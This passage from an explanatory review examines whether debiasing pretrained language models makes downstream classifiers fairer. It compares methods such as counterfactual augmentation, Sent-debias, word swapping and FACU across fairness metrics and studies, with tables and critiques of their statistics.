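| CDA | 0.055 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
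| Sent-debias | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.031 |

Sent-debias alone widened the gap from 0.044 to 0.074 for BERT-large, even though it lowered CF from 0.116 to 0.069. Both measures moved in the same directions for ALBERT-large, but its figures are less reliable because its accuracy varied so much between splits. Combining CDA with swapping did as well here as swapping alone for BERT-large and slightly worse for ALBERT-large.

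Moderation systems can also be unfair by raising false alarms more often for comments about one gender. On the original data, the gap in false alarm rates was larger than TPRD. It was 0.118 for untreated BERT-large and between 0.108 and 0.128 after debiasing. Swapping reduced it to 0.065. For ALBERT-large, swapping reduced the gap from 0.115 to 0.029 but lowered accuracy by two percentage points or slightly more.

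The lowest TPRD for each model is misleading. For BERT-large it is 0.014, from Context-debias with scrubbing, but that classifier labeled only 70% of the comments about women correctly, compared with about 89% or 90% for the other BERT classifiers. For ALBERT-large it is 0.011, from Sent-debias with scrubbing, and that classifier labeled 69% of the comments about women correctly.

A useless classifier can still get a perfect fairness score. If it labels every comment non-toxic, it recognises none of the toxic comments about women or men, so both rates are 0. If it labels every comment toxic, both rates are 1. There is no gap in either case, and Borkan and colleagues note that equality "always trivially holds" at these two extremes. CF is also zero, since swapping words cannot change the label if every comment gets the same one.

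Something like this probably happened in some of the ten runs. The 70% accuracy has a margin of 22 points, as you would expect if, for example, six runs reached 89% and four only 42%. If the four failed runs had no gap, the other six would have to average about 0.023 to produce the reported 0.014. An average of 0.023 is close to the 0.026 from scrubbing alone.

Failures of this kind are a known problem. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) reports that training runs differing only in their random seed sometimes produce degenerate models, especially with BERT-large on small datasets. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) studies runs, at the learning rate Tokpo and colleagues used, that end no more accurate than always choosing the most common label. Still, the 2023 study gives no results for single runs, and accuracy on comments about men fell much less, to 87%. A model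 that always gave the same answer would produce that difference only if the share of toxic comments was very different in the selected comments about women and about men.

### Why a classifier can pass one test and fail the other

Tokpo and colleagues report that TPRD and CF generally rise and fall together. For the twelve BERT classifiers trained on biographies, the correlation calculated from their figures is about 0.6. It rises to almost 0.9 without the three that use Sent-debias, so the agreement depends a good deal on the methods included.

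There is no general reason to expect a classifier that does well on TPRD to do well on CF, or the reverse. TPRD, a group-based measure, compares real texts about women with real texts about men, while CF compares texts with edited copies of themselves. Garg and colleagues write that a classifier may satisfy one kind of fairness "while completely failing the other". Their placeholder method brought the counterfactual gap to zero for the listed terms, but the average gap in true positive rates between identity groups grew from 0.082 to 0.114.

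Theoretical work supports the distinction. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) proves that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equal true and false positive rates only under particular assumptions about how gender, the text and the correct label affect one another. Demographic parity requires a classifier to give each group the same share of positive predictions. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) shows that for any classifier that meets this requirement, one can construct a causal account that fits the data but makes the classifier counterfactually unfair.

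Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, demonstrate the difference with a simple occupation classifier that adds up a weight for each word in a biography. When they set the weights of all explicitly gendered words to zero, the counterfactual gap necessarily fell to zero for every occupation. The group-based gap remained for most occupations because other words still distinguished women's biographies from men's. With the ordinary weights, the two measures sometimes gave opposite results. The classifier recognised female DJs 11.5 percentage points less often than male DJs, yet changing a DJ's biography to feminine words raised recognition by 0.8 points.

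They also fine-tuned versions of ALBERT-large on the biographies, using all 28 occupations, including one version that Webster and colleagues had pretrained with CDA. The table gives both gaps in true positive rates, in percentage points, combined over the occupations and averaged over three runs.

| Method | Group-based gap | Counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| CDA | 8.4 | 2.8 |
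| swapping | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| CDA and swapping | 7.6 | 0.2 |
| reweighting | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| reweighting and swapping | 4.3 | 0.1 |

Reweighting makes rare combinations, such as male nurses, count for more in training. It nearly halved the group-based gap, while swapping barely changed it, probably because changing the pronouns in a male surgeon's biography does not produce the biography of a real female surgeon, who may describe her work differently. Reweighting gives more influence to real biographies of the underrepresented gender, which include differences beyond pronouns.

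For toxic comments, CF has another weakness, which Garg and colleagues call asymmetric counterfactuals. "Women belong in the kitchen" is an insult in a way that "men belong in the kitchen" is not, so a good classifier should treat the two differently, but doing so worsens its CF score. Swapping the gendered words also gives the second sentence the label of the first, which may be wrong.

### Which conclusions hold

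The results support the paper's main conclusion that none of the three methods consistently makes classifiers fairer by itself. The study compared each method with an untreated model on original data, across two models and two tasks. TPRD fell in four of these twelve comparisons and rose in eight. The largest fall, from 0.077 to 0.064, is within the error margins. The data are too noisy to rule out a small benefit, but a large and dependable one would have shown up. Chen and colleagues also found no such benefit for CDA.

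The conclusion that the task's own data matter more also holds. Swapping lowered TPRD in all sixteen comparisons, whichever version of the model Tokpo and colleagues used. The comparisons are not independent, because they share the same data, but chance alone would rarely produce such a uniform result. But the reduction for biographies was only 8% to 19%, and Chen and colleagues also found a small reduction. The larger reductions on the Jigsaw data are less certain, because Chen and colleagues, who selected their comments differently, found no clear reduction there.

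The evidence does not support the claim that combining CDA with swapping gives the best TPRD. The claim is based on differences of 0.006 and is false for the Jigsaw data. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the combination did no better than swapping alone.

There is better support for combining CDA with scrubbing. In all four comparisons, CF was lower with both than with scrubbing alone. For BERT-large on biographies, it fell from 0.033 to 0.014. A scrubbed training set contains almost no gendered words, so fine-tuning cannot teach the classifier to ignore them, and the classifier has to rely on what the pretrained model has learned about them. De-Arteaga and colleagues had seen this in an older kind of network, which gave more weight to "she" in new texts after training on scrubbed biographies than after training on the full ones. A less biased pretrained model can help then, although swapping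 without any debiasing produced an even lower CF in all four cases.

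## What other intervention and correlation studies found

Other researchers have tested whether bias passes from a language model to the systems built on it, and their answers conflict. They used two designs, which support different conclusions.

In an intervention study, researchers change the language model, train a classifier on it as usual, and compare the result with a classifier built on the unchanged model. If only the bias changed, that change caused any difference in fairness. Tokpo and colleagues used this design. In a correlation study, researchers check whether high intrinsic bias goes with high extrinsic bias, across many models or across the occupations within one model. This shows only an association. The pretraining text and the biographies contain similar stereotypes, so the two biases can match even if neither causes the other.

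### Debiasing during an earlier task

Jin and colleagues found that debiasing can carry over to a later round of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while reducing its bias, rather than debiasing the pretrained model itself. They then discarded the final classification layer and fine-tuned the rest on new data without any debiasing. For hate speech, they penalised the model for relying on words such as "Muslim", measuring that reliance by how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. For gender, they trained a second classifier to detect gender from the embeddings, and trained the model to make that classifier fail.

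The extra round of fine-tuning could affect fairness by itself, so they also ran it without debiasing. The table compares the results, and lower scores are better. Each hate speech score is the sum of the gaps between the false alarm rate for each group term and the overall rate. The biography scores are average gaps in true positive rates, in percentage points. In coreference resolution, a system decides whom a pronoun refers to, and the score is the difference in F1 between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them.

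| Final task | No earlier task | Earlier task, no debiasing | Earlier task, debiasing | Debiasing in the final task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Hate speech on Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Occupations from biographies | 13.8 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| Coreference resolution | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | not reported |

Debiasing the earlier task improved every score, but by less than a comparison with the first column suggests. On Gab, a social network, the score fell by 7.8, but the extra fine-tuning alone accounts for 6.0 of that. For biographies, debiasing improved the score by 0.6 points, about the size of the variation between runs. For coreference, the earlier task made the system less fair, and debiasing only partly reversed this. Debiasing the final task directly worked better for hate speech and biographies, but it did not reduce false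 alarms about African American English in a classifier of toxic tweets. That classifier correctly passed 79% of tweets in this dialect without debiasing, 77% or 78% with direct debiasing, and 80% or 81% after debiasing in an earlier task.

They suggest that some of the benefit lasts in hate speech detection because the earlier training leaves the model giving little importance to group terms, and in a state where small changes to its parameters hardly alter that importance. The next round of fine-tuning would therefore change that importance little at first.

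### Debiasing before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues tested the bias transfer hypothesis more directly by changing RoBERTa before any fine-tuning. They used scrubbed biographies for 28 occupations and nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. In the comments, they looked for false alarms involving 50 identity terms.

For the biographies, they applied Sent-debias at many strengths, including negative ones that add bias. Intrinsic bias changed as intended, but the classifier still recognised male surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female ones. At 50 times the standard strength, the gaps across occupations still correlated at 0.96 with those of the untreated model.

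They also gave RoBERTa random weights, which removed everything it had learned in pretraining. After fine-tuning, its gaps across occupations correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary model. The randomized model learned much the same pattern from the biographies, so pretraining wasn't necessary to produce it.

Before any intervention, intrinsic and extrinsic bias correlated at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. In a regression, the fine-tuning data explained most of this correlation. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation rose by 10%, the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates rose by 6.5%. A fall in intrinsic bias as large as the one Sent-debias achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio, in the wrong direction.

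Tokpo and colleagues object to the use of attribute-LPBS with Sent-debias in this study. Their objection weakens the claim that intrinsic bias really fell, and therefore the inference that a real fall would not help. But bias measured with target-LPBS, the alternative they suggest, also fell under Sent-debias. The objection also doesn't apply to the model with random weights, because it had no stereotypes from pretraining that could be hidden.

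Pretraining did matter for some comments. When Steed and colleagues deleted every comment containing an identity term from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model kept almost the same pattern of false alarms, with a correlation of 0.93, while the correlation for the model with random weights fell to 0.09. The pretrained model labelled a text consisting only of the word "gay" as toxic. It had apparently learned from web text that the word is often an insult, and the fine-tuning data contained nothing to correct this. These results fit the earlier finding that CDA lowered CF when Tokpo and colleagues combined it with scrubbing. Stereotypes from pretraining seem to matter most where the fine-tuning data contain no relevant evidence.

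In Steed's experiments, balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies hardly changed the gaps, but Orgad and colleagues found that it clearly helped. So although the advice is to work on the task's data, some changes to the data may not help.

### Balancing answers in newer models

The strongest evidence that debiasing can carry over comes from Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They studied Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3, generative models with 8, 2 and 3.8 billion parameters. Their method, Fairness-Aware Concept Unlearning or FACU, uses questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. It trains the model to give both answers about the same probability by minimising

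$$L=-\lambda_1L_{\text{unlearn}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{learn}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{gap}}+\lambda_4L_{\text{norm}}$$

The first term lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer, and the second raises the probability of the opposite answer. $L_{\text{gap}}$ is the squared difference between the two probabilities, so it penalises a preference in either direction. $L_{\text{norm}}$ keeps the model's predictions on neutral questions close to the original ones. The λs are weights.

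Llama originally gave the stereotyped answer a probability of 0.78 and the opposite answer 0.22. After FACU, these were 0.53 and 0.47. The gap term was essential for Gemma. Without it, Gemma gave the opposite answer a probability of 1.00, so one bias replaced another. FACU also reduced bias on two test sets not used in training, but sometimes only slightly. For Phi, the average gap on one of them fell from 0.631 to 0.600.

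Arzaghi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on three tables of personal data, with each row written out as text, such as "sex is Male. age is 31". ACS Employment contains 22,835 people from a US survey, and the model predicts whether each person is employed. Adult contains 48,842 people, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000. German Credit contains 1,000 loan applicants, whom the model classifies as good or bad risks.

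They measured the gaps between women and men in accuracy, in the share of positive predictions (the demographic parity gap), and in equalised odds, which adds the gaps in true and false positive rates. Across three models and three datasets, this gave 27 comparisons, and FACU narrowed the gap in 23 of them.

Three of the four failures were on German Credit. The worst was with Llama, whose demographic parity gap rose from 0.050 to 0.118 and equalised odds gap from 0.130 to 0.240. But neither the failures nor the successes on this dataset mean much, because the fine-tuned models were less accurate than a program that approves everyone. They were right for only 64% to 68% of applicants, whereas about 70% are good risks.

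On the two larger datasets, 17 of 18 comparisons improved, mostly by small amounts. The equalised odds gap fell by 4% to 11%. Arzaghi and colleagues averaged these figures over three splits of the data but gave no error margins. Their significance tests counted the improvements and ignored how large they were. The tests gave p = 0.019 for both demographic parity and equalised odds, but p = 0.089 for the accuracy gap, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. They treated the nine comparisons for each measure as independent, although the comparisons share models and datasets.

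Another weakness is how Arzaghi and colleagues chose checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. They kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the test data and measured fairness on the same data. This does not obviously favour FACU, because they did not choose the checkpoint for fairness. But an engineer can't use the answers for future cases to choose a checkpoint, so the accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high.

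FACU may have done better than the methods Tokpo and colleagues tested for two reasons. First, Arzaghi and colleagues added questions about income and employment to its training to match the later tasks, so it is less general than a method meant to make a model fairer for any task. Second, the data state each person's sex in a fixed phrase. Weakening the link between "male" and money acts directly on that phrase, whereas a biography can reveal gender through all its words and topics. Some other columns, such as occupation, still correlate with sex, but they give fewer clues than free text. The results are good evidence that debiasing can survive fine-tuning, but they do not show that it would help with biographies.

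### Correlations between bias scores

The earlier correlation studies mostly found weak or inconsistent links. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) studied static word2vec and fastText embeddings. It compared their WEAT scores with gaps in precision and recall for coreference resolution in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish.

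The study is partly an intervention, because the researchers deliberately made the embeddings more or less biased to obtain a wide range of scores. They did this either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart. No relationship held across all the tasks. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation for coreference with word2vec, where WEAT and the task's test set share many career words. For recall in English hate speech detection, the correlation was positive when they moved the vectors but negative when they changed the training text. The method used to reduce a bias score can therefore matter more than the size of the reduction.

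Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 models, including versions of BERT, ALBERT and GPT-2. One of their intrinsic scores, CEAT, measures whether embeddings of group terms lie closer to pleasant or unpleasant words. For gender, its correlation with bias was −0.12 in each of two kinds of fine-tuned toxicity classifiers. Its correlation with differences in the toxicity of text the models generated was 0.21.

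Because pleasantness and toxicity differ, Cao and colleagues replaced CEAT's word lists with toxic and non-toxic words. The correlation with generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91, but for the fine-tuned classifiers it rose only to 0.04 and 0.17. The 0.91 figure is based on about a dozen models, since several of the 19 were unsuitable for generating text, and the researchers picked the words by hand.

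Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that a weak correlation should not be surprising. They show theoretically that stereotyped associations and unequal performance are independent, so reducing one can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Their tests of language models found no obvious correlation. They recommend working on fairness directly and see debiasing as a way to prevent stereotyped text and poor inferences.

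### Why prompted models look different

The results change sharply when people give a model instructions instead of fine-tuning it. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied Falcon, Mistral and two sizes of Llama 3. They used sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun, and in half of them the pronoun could refer to either person. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was masculine than when it was feminine.

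They calculated this score first when the model continued a text, which they treat as its intrinsic bias, and again when it answered a multiple-choice question. The two scores had a correlation across occupations of at least 0.94 for every model. The correlation was at least 0.97 when they asked the models to reason step by step, and at least 0.90 when they varied the examples in the prompt. Prompts intended to reduce bias did not work consistently across models and tasks.

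These correlations show that the pattern of bias persists after prompting, but they don't show how much bias remains. Suppose the scores for three occupations are 40, 20 and −30 before prompting and 4, 2 and −3 afterwards. The correlation is 1, although nine tenths of the bias has gone. Similarly, the average bias of the 70-billion-parameter Llama fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when it answered questions without examples. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about cause, and they did not test whether debiasing a model improves its answers to prompts.

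Unlike most earlier studies, theirs uses prompts and applies the same metric to the intrinsic and extrinsic tests. It also uses the same sentences for both, so they are nearly the same test in different words. A high correlation between them is therefore much less surprising than one between, say, SEAT and the true positive rates of an occupation classifier.

No single experiment here varies both factors, but some results help to separate them:

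- When Cao and colleagues aligned the metrics, the correlation rose greatly for generated text but remained weak for fine-tuned classifiers. A mismatch between metrics therefore explains part of the contrast, but probably not all of it.
- Steed and colleagues measured the same intrinsic bias before and after fine-tuning. The bias in the fine-tuning data explained almost all of the apparent link between the two measurements.
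- Sivakumar and colleagues compared base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Using one metric for both, they found correlations above 0.98 for Mistral and Falcon, so changing a model's parameters does not by itself erase the pattern.

The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning on labelled data weakens the link when the labels have a strong pattern of their own, as they do in the biographies. A prompt with no examples provides no such data, so the model's output depends on its earlier training. If this is right, debiasing the model matters more for current chatbots than for the classifiers Tokpo and colleagues studied, although a correlation alone can't show that debiasing would work.

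### Combining methods

The recommendation to combine debiasing with other measures has some earlier support. Tokpo and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues on abusive language, in which debiased static embeddings and swapping together gave the fairest results. Arzaghi and colleagues provide newer evidence. They combined FACU with swapping, adding a copy of each person's record with the sex changed and related details adjusted. In one set of experiments, they kept the language model frozen and trained only a simple classifier on its embeddings. These are the demographic parity gaps for ACS Employment:

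| Model | Untreated | FACU | Swapping | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.084 | 0.071 | 0.080 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.071 | 0.054 | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Phi-3 | 0.075 | 0.063 | 0.073 | 0.016 |

For Llama, the two methods together reduced the gap by 0.070, compared with 0.013 and 0.004 separately, which add up to only 0.017. The other models show the same pattern, and accuracy did not fall.

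This large benefit mostly disappeared when Arzaghi and colleagues fine-tuned the language model itself, as Tokpo and colleagues had done. After fine-tuning, Llama's gap on the same dataset was 0.051 without either method, 0.045 with FACU, 0.049 with swapping and 0.050 with both. Across all models, datasets and measures, using both methods beat using each one alone in 20 of 27 comparisons with frozen embeddings, but in only 7 of 27 with fine-tuned models.

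Arzaghi and colleagues report lower p-values for the combination than for FACU alone, but the tests are not comparable. The published values match a test on frozen and fine-tuned models together for the combination, and a test on only fine-tuned models for FACU. Among the fine-tuned models, both approaches improved demographic parity in eight of nine comparisons.

Some combinations widened the demographic parity gap. With frozen Gemma embeddings on German Credit, the gap was 0.063 untreated, 0.035 with swapping, and 0.085 with swapping and FACU. Arzaghi and colleagues also tried self-debiasing, which prompts the fine-tuned model to revise its answers. For Phi on ACS Employment, self-debiasing raised the gap from 0.075 to 0.088, and adding FACU raised it to 0.157.

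Jin and colleagues also had mixed results. Compared with debiasing only the final task, debiasing both the earlier and the final task lowered the hate speech score on Gab from 4.2 to 3.4 but raised it on Stormfront from 3.8 to 4.5. An engineer who combines methods therefore has to measure fairness on the task itself, with each method alone and with both.

Better swapped text might make such combinations more useful. In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023), Tokpo and Calders trained a language model to write the swapped text, aiming to avoid the errors and gaps that come with word lists.
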